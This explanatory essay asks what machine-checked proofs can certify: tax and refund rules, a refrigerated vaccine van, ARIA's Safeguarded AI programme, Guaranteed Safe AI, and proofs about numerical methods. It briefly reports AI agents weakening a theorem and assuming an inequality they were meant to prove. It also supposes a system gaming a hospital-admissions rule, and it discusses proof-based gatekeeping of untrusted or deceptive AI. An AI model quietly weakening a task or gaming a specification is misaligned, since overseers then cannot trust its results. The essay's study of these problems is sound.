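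A system can also answer "undetermined", as Amazon's does with its "Satisfiable" verdict. This is more informative than a missing proof in mathematics, where the prover may have failed. Here the solver has found two situations that fit the rules, one in which the answer is right and one in which it is wrong. However, the system will give this verdict only if the translation left the question open. If a model's translation counts bicycles as vehicles, the system will give a definite answer, and the customer won't learn that there was any doubt.

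When the wording has more than one meaning, the system can show the answer under each. Ryanair's policy offers a possible refund if departure is delayed by at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the flight anyway can claim it. Both readings allow a refund for a passenger who gave up and went home, but the answer for one who flew depends on the reading. The park's policy has a less obvious ambiguity. If "final expense" meant the full $38.13 admission fee instead of what the visitor spends, the tax would be higher and the senior would need $35.94, so the chatbot's "no" would have been correct.

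This works well when there are one or two ambiguous terms. Ten terms with two readings each could give 1,024 combinations, though many would lead to the same answer. And the system can show only the readings that a person or model has supplied. Amazon's service finds a second reading when its three models produce different readings, so it will miss an ambiguity if all three produce the same one.

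Machines can find conflicts between rules more easily than they can settle them. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) used Prolog to expose an inconsistency in the US tax code that GPT-4o, which is much older than today's models, struggled to find without expert guidance. In Ryanair's policy, one sentence denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, while a later passage allows them for passengers the airline refused to board. Amazon's service flagged the contradiction in its translation of the policy, but a person could see that the later passage was an exception.

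Whoever repairs a rule also needs the authority to change it. An airline can rewrite its refund policy to state what it intended, but a software company can't rewrite the tax code. If the company's program follows one of two possible readings, a court may choose the other. Merigoux and colleagues quote a 1956 article by the legal scholar Layman Allen, an early advocate of logic in law, who thought that the courts' work of filling gaps in legislation "cannot and should not be entirely eliminated".

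### Which questions fit

The method fits questions whose terms refer to things people can count, measure or look up, and whose rules specify which exception takes precedence. Examples include how much tax someone owes on agreed figures, whether a parent qualifies for a benefit given their children's ages, and whether a new version of a form gives every taxpayer the same result as the old one.

Machine-checked proof doesn't suit questions about whether a driver took reasonable care, whether an official should show mercy, or how a judge will rule on a new kind of vehicle. Someone could write a definition of "reasonable" and prove things from it, but people would then dispute the definition. Any answer about how a judge will rule is a prediction, which can't be proved from the text of the law.

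Many questions mix the two, and for these the system can prove a conditional answer. It could tell the person with two homes that if the flat was their principal residence for two of the last five years, and no listed exception applies, they owe no federal income tax on a profit of $200,000. A lawyer can then concentrate on whether the flat meets those conditions, because the proof covers the rest. Someone without a lawyer may remember only that they owe nothing, so the system should state the conditions as prominently as the result.

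## Could claims about the physical world carry proofs?

A taxpayer usually knows their own income, so a proof can start from that figure and establish the rest. With questions about the physical world, most of the doubt is about the facts. Suppose a hospital receives a van-load of vaccine that spoils above 8°C. The van's thermometer took a reading every ten minutes, and none was above 6°C. The hospital wants to know whether the vaccine went above 8°C between readings.

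```lean
theorem stayed_cold (T : ℝ → ℝ)
    (model : ∀ s t, |T s - T t| ≤ 0.3 * |s - t|)
    (readings : ∀ n : ℤ, T (10 * n) ≤ 6) :
    ∀ t, T t ≤ 8
```

Here `T` gives the temperature at each time in minutes. For simplicity, the journey has no beginning or end. The hypothesis `model` is that the temperature changes by at most 0.3 degrees a minute, and `readings` contains the measurements. Every moment is within five minutes of a reading, so the temperature never exceeded 7.5°C.

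Nobody could prove this conclusion without the two hypotheses, because Lean's axioms are compatible both with a van whose cooling failed on Tuesday and with one whose cooling worked. A proof about the physical world therefore has the form "if this model of the world holds and these measurements are right, then $P$". Someone could write the model and measurements as axioms instead, but they would still have to be true.

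### Adding up the doubts

The hospital's answer may be wrong because a premise is false. The thermometer may read three degrees too low, or the driver may have left the doors open, so that the air warmed faster than 0.3 degrees a minute. The formal statement may also be unfaithful, for instance if `T` is the temperature beside the thermometer and the vaccine was against a warm wall. Finally, the checker may have accepted an invalid proof. If none of these things happened, the answer is true, so

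$$P(\text{answer wrong}) \le P(\text{premise false}) + P(\text{translation wrong}) + P(\text{checker errs})$$

This holds even if the three problems tend to occur together. If the chances were, say, 5%, 2% and one in a million, the answer would have at most a 7.0001% chance of being wrong. A perfect checker would lower that limit to 7%, while a second thermometer that halved the risk of a false premise would lower it to about 4.5%. The true chance may be smaller, since the vaccine could have stayed cold even with the doors open.

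A proof helps by replacing unchecked reasoning, which may contain mistakes of its own. An engineer who worked out this example by hand might slip once in a thousand times, so the bound without a proof would be 7.1%, and the proof removes only about 1.4% of the doubt. But if the argument ran to hundreds of pages and had a 20% chance of containing a mistake, the bound would be 27%, and a proof would remove about three-quarters of it. Write $r$ for the chance of a mistake in the unchecked reasoning, and $p$, $t$ and $c$ for the chances of a false premise, a wrong translation and a checker error. The share of the bound that the proof removes is

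$$\frac{r-c}{p+t+r}$$

So a proof is most valuable when the reasoning is hard and the premises are secure.

Long-term predictions have less secure premises, because the model must stay accurate throughout. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, consider a plan proved safe for $n$ steps in a model that is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. The plan should then be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If each step is an hour, this lower bound after a year is only 42% when $\varepsilon$ is one in ten thousand, but 99% when it is one in a million.

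### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues make the strongest proposal for bringing such proofs into the physical world. Their 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They want a powerful AI system to come with a world model, which is a mathematical description of how its actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then establishes how well the system meets the specification in that model. For a world model $W$ and a specification $S$, the result might be

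$$W \models P(\text{system violates } S) \le \delta$$

Martinez Suñe, who works on formal verification at the British research agency ARIA, says the specification can allow a small probability of harm, so "guaranteed" doesn't have to mean that $\delta$ is zero.

For a self-driving car, the specification would be a ranked set of rules about safe and lawful driving. The world model would describe the road, the weather, the car's parts, and how other drivers and pedestrians might behave. While the car is moving, monitors would check that the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system with simpler rules would take over if they didn't.

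Dalrymple and colleagues consider testing alone inadequate. A car that has driven a million miles safely may become less safe once other drivers get used to such cars and behave more aggressively around them. A world model would be wrong about those drivers too, but the assumption would be explicit in the model, so somebody could watch for the change. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This improvement is good evidence for mathematical models, although engineers achieved it without machine-checked proofs.

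The proposal covers a wide range of rigour. The weakest world model that Dalrymple and colleagues grade is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Better ones are causal models that experts have audited, or models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. At the top of the scale, no world model is needed because the specification holds in every possible world. Theorems of pure mathematics belong at this level, unlike the theorem about the van.

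In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further and call mathematical proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or "do what is provably impossible". They would extend Necula's proof-carrying code to machines. A computer chip would run a program only with a proof that the program follows the rules, and drones and DNA synthesisers would need similar proofs before flying or making a sequence. An untrusted AI could still look for the plans and proofs. They expect the programs that run in the end to be ordinary code that AI has written or extracted from neural networks, because the networks are too messy to verify.

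However, a proof shows only that something can't happen in the model. A real drone may do something the model left out. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware.

### Can anyone model cells and people?

A proof that a new DNA sequence can't harm anyone would need a model of what the sequence does in a human body. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with a minimal set of genes. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, most of them far more complicated, and an infection can last for weeks.

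Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answers such objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model has to be accurate but not exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. If the model is right, a proof that covers everything it allows also covers what really happens. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people the same way, by listing a set of things a person might do and requiring the system to be safe whichever one the person chooses.

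It is hard to make the set large enough to include what can actually happen and small enough to be useful. If a pedestrian might run into the road at any moment and at any speed, we can hardly prove a car safe unless it stays parked. If the model excludes sudden runs, the proof doesn't cover a child who chases a ball into the road. Hatfield-Dodds thinks it "risible" to claim that anyone can find useful and sound approximations for the problems that matter. Another commenter asked Ammann how to approximate human psychology well enough to show that an AI won't exploit it. The critics have the better argument, at least about psychology, because nobody has shown what such a model would look like.

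Omohundro, replying to Ammann's post, gives a more practical answer for DNA. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper would stop the synthesis machine from making any others. This seems feasible, but the proof would establish only that a sequence is on the list. The board, rather than a program, would have to judge whether it is harmless, and a researcher with a new sequence would have to wait for approval.

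### Starting conditions and specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't predict what happens in a particular body, because the result also depends on the body's initial state. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from physics, so people have to infer them from measurements and allow for the remaining uncertainty. Collecting those measurements can be harder than building the model. In 2024 researchers at Google and Harvard published a 1.4-petabyte map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole.

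A safety proof could also become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories, as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel warns in a passage quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). This objection is weaker. Physicists already know that their theories work extremely well under everyday conditions, so a new theory of gravity is unlikely to change predictions about a refrigerated van. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest adding a requirement that the system stay within those conditions.

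Specifications are a more serious problem. If the rule is that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, somebody has to define "harmful", and the effect of advice depends on who follows it and how. A rule against advice the system believes is harmful would require a way to read its beliefs. The rule could instead limit something measurable, such as hospital admissions, but a capable system might then keep admissions low by discouraging people from going to hospital.

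Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a specification for a whole system can be easier to write than one for its parts. An engineer can require that a car never hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can define what every pedestrian looks like to a camera. They also note that most approaches to AI safety need some formal definition of what the system should do. That is a fair reply to a critic who prefers one of those approaches, but someone still has to write the definition.

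They give a similar reply about world models, saying that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world. But a proof leaves out whatever the designers forgot to model, which a test on a real device would include. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out plans dangerous enough to threaten humanity, then accurate models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because the AI's knowledge may be in a form that nobody can audit, and causing one disaster may take less knowledge than ruling out all of them.

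### What ARIA's programme has shown

Critics have also called the proposal "vaporware", meaning a product announced but not built. The main practical test is ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched and Ammann now directs. It originally aimed to show AI systems doing valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees.

The programme has moved away from physical systems. In an interview published in November (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple says he stopped plans for a dedicated machine-learning team because general AI models were improving so quickly that he expected the necessary abilities to arrive anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann reports that the £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for writing and checking proofs. She also thinks an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers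 has become less likely. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on software that controls physical processes, and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects instead.

None of this shows that guarantees about physical systems are impossible, and ARIA says it made the change because of the pace of AI progress. But by December 2026 it had not announced any deployed physical system with the kind of guarantee it first had in mind. The most relevant project it describes is about medicine supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes, and began working with companies on applications, but ARIA mentions no proof about a real shipment.

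For climate models, epidemiology and similar sciences, Ammann now suggests "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". A proof might show, for example, that the parts of a climate model use the same units and don't create energy from nothing. Such a proof would be useful, but a consistent model can still make a bad forecast.

### Proofs about scientific calculations

Scientists often use equations that nobody can solve exactly, such as those for the flow of heat through a wall. A computer calculates the temperature only at points on a grid and estimates how it changes in between. If $f$ is a smooth function and neighbouring grid points are a distance $d$ apart, then

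$$f''(x) = \frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{f(x+d)-f(x)}{d} - \frac{f(x)-f(x-d)}{d}\right) + O(d^2)$$

The two fractions in brackets are the average slopes just after and just before $x$. Their difference, divided by $d$, approximates the second derivative $f''$, which measures how sharply the curve bends. The term $O(d^2)$ means the error shrinks at least as fast as $d^2$, so halving $d$ cuts the error to about a quarter.

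In *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing*, Tekriwal, Teranishi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents translate written proofs of such facts into Lean. Codex, using GPT-6 Astra, proved the error bounds for the standard two- and three-dimensional versions in ten minutes. A more accurate method required a theorem about functions of several variables. Codex first weakened the theorem to a single variable, then left it unproved when reminded of its instructions. Aristotle then proved the theorem for several variables in about 12 minutes.

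They also formalized proofs that certain methods for solving large systems of equations converge to the right answer. Claude proved 8 of the 11 steps for one family of methods, and Aristotle proved the rest. These theorems assume exact real numbers, whereas computers round. A separate theorem covers rounding when a computer adds $n$ numbers in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on. The computed total is the exact sum of slightly altered inputs, and the relative change to each input is at most

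$$\frac{\ell u}{1-\ell u}, \qquad \ell = \lceil \log_2 n \rceil$$

where $u$ is the largest relative error from rounding once. For a million numbers in standard double precision, $\ell$ is 20 and the limit is about $2\times10^{-15}$. The theorem requires every intermediate result to stay within the range the computer can represent.

Claude needed six attempts to formalize that theorem correctly. Its first version used a number format with no upper limit and assumed a key inequality it was supposed to prove. Tekriwal and colleagues had to find these faults by reading the statements, and they conclude that experts should remain responsible for the specifications.

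Each theorem certifies a mathematical property of a method. The convergence theorems don't account for rounding, and the rounding theorem covers only addition. Tekriwal and colleagues also proved that a code generator may replace one mathematical expression with another, but they left for later work the proof that its low-level code implements the expression. None of the theorems shows that the equation describes a real wall, which may contain damp or a hole that the equation ignores. Still, errors in numerical methods are hard to spot by eye, so a proof can remove much of the doubt about a calculation.

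### Controlling a machine

Engineers can also prove things about a machine whose behaviour they can model. Suppose the van's cooling system is set to 5°C, and $x$ is the difference between the van's temperature and that target. Every ten minutes the controller halves $x$, while heat from outside changes the temperature by $w$, which is at most one degree.

```lean
theorem stays_safe (x w : ℝ) (hx : |x| ≤ 2) (hw : |w| ≤ 1) :
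    |x / 2 + w| ≤ 2 := by
  rw [abs_le] at hx hw ⊢
  constructor <;> linarith [hx.1, hx.2, hw.1, hw.2]
```

If the temperature starts within two degrees of the target, it is still within two degrees at the next step, and therefore at every later step. The model covers every pattern of outside heat up to the limit, which no number of test drives could do. This sound overapproximation is especially useful because engineers can measure how fast heat gets in and leave a safety margin.

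More complicated machines need a cleverer argument. Ammann describes certificates such as Lyapunov functions, which act like a measure of energy that falls as the machine settles. An AI can search for a suitable function, which can itself be a neural network, and a small program can check that the function has the required properties.

The proof covers the controller and the modelled machine together. If someone props the van's door open and $w$ reaches three degrees, the theorem is still true, but the vaccine may spoil. The van should therefore have a monitor that raises an alarm when the temperature changes faster than the model allows. Hatfield-Dodds approves of such monitors but considers them pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but this one is conditional, so a monitor is useful for detecting a failed premise if the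 alarm comes early enough for someone to act.

### Signed measurements

The hospital also has to trust the readings. The thermometer could sign each one with a secret cryptographic key, and anyone with the matching public key could check the signature. The secure machines Tegmark and Omohundro propose would check signatures, among other things, before acting.

If the signature scheme is secure, a valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this number. If the key has never left the thermometer, the driver can't have altered the reading afterwards. The thermometer can also sign the time and a serial number, so the hospital will notice if the driver deletes the warm readings.

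But the signature doesn't show that the thermometer was accurate or close to the vaccine. Dalrymple and colleagues propose sensors that erase their keys if tampered with, which makes it harder to steal a key or change the electronics. The driver could still put an ice pack beside an untouched sensor, which would then sign false readings of the load's temperature. In the error bound, a signature reduces one part of the chance that a premise is false.

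### Proofs that a computer ran a program

A laboratory may want to publish an average without revealing its patients' records. It can first publish a cryptographic fingerprint $k$ of the records, which fixes them without showing them. With a zero-knowledge proof it can then convince a regulator that it knows records $w$ for which

$$\text{fingerprint}(w) = k \quad\text{and}\quad F(w) = y$$

where $F$ is the program they agreed on and $y$ is the published average. The regulator learns that the program gives this result on those records, but not what the records contain. The proof doesn't show that the patients exist, that the nurses measured them correctly, or that $F$ is a sensible analysis. Unlike a Lean proof, it usually also relies on the assumption that nobody has enough computing power to forge one.

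Other methods save the recipient from repeating a long calculation. Suppose a supplier has multiplied two large tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$, and claims that the product is $C$. The recipient picks a column $v$ of random zeros and ones and checks whether

$$A(Bv) = Cv$$

If $C$ is wrong, this check catches the error at least half the time, so a wrong product has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 independent checks. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes about a trillion multiplications, while the 20 checks take a few billion simple operations.

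An interactive proof extends this idea to more complicated claims by letting the recipient ask the supplier a series of random questions. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, a paper on Ammann's reading list by Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum, applies the idea to trained AI models. The model must give an answer and then convince a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. The verifier has only a small chance of accepting a wrong answer, even from a badly trained or deceptive model. But this requires a definition of a correct answer that the verifier can use, which exists for a greatest common divisor but not for next month's weather.

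A proof can show at most that a stated AI model produced a forecast from stated inputs. It can't show whether the forecast will come true. Such a proof could expose a company that promised its best model and used a cheaper one.

### Which claims benefit most

The table ranks claims by the share of the doubt about each claim that a proof can remove. Nobody has measured these shares, so the ranking is a judgement based on the error bound.

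| Claim | What a proof can certify | What remains in doubt | Doubt removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| This program gives this output on this input | The whole claim | Faults in the checker or the cryptography | Nearly all |
| This numerical method has at most this error | The error bound | Whether the code follows the method | Most |
| This machine stays within safe limits | Safety in the modelled conditions | Unmodelled faults and conditions | Some to most |
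| This shipment stayed cold | The step from readings to conclusion | The thermometer and where it was | Little |
| The climate or an epidemic will develop this way | That the model is consistent | Whether the model is right | Little |
| This advice or new DNA sequence will harm nobody | Consequences of assumptions about people or cells | Nearly all the assumptions | Almost none |

Sometimes people can redesign a system so that its safety depends on a claim that is easier to check. Omohundro's list of permitted DNA sequences replaces a question about biology, at the bottom of the table, with one that a program can answer by looking up the sequence. Similarly, the hospital could label each box of vaccine with a chemical strip that permanently changes colour above 8°C. A nurse could then check each box without a model of the van, although she would still have to trust the strip.
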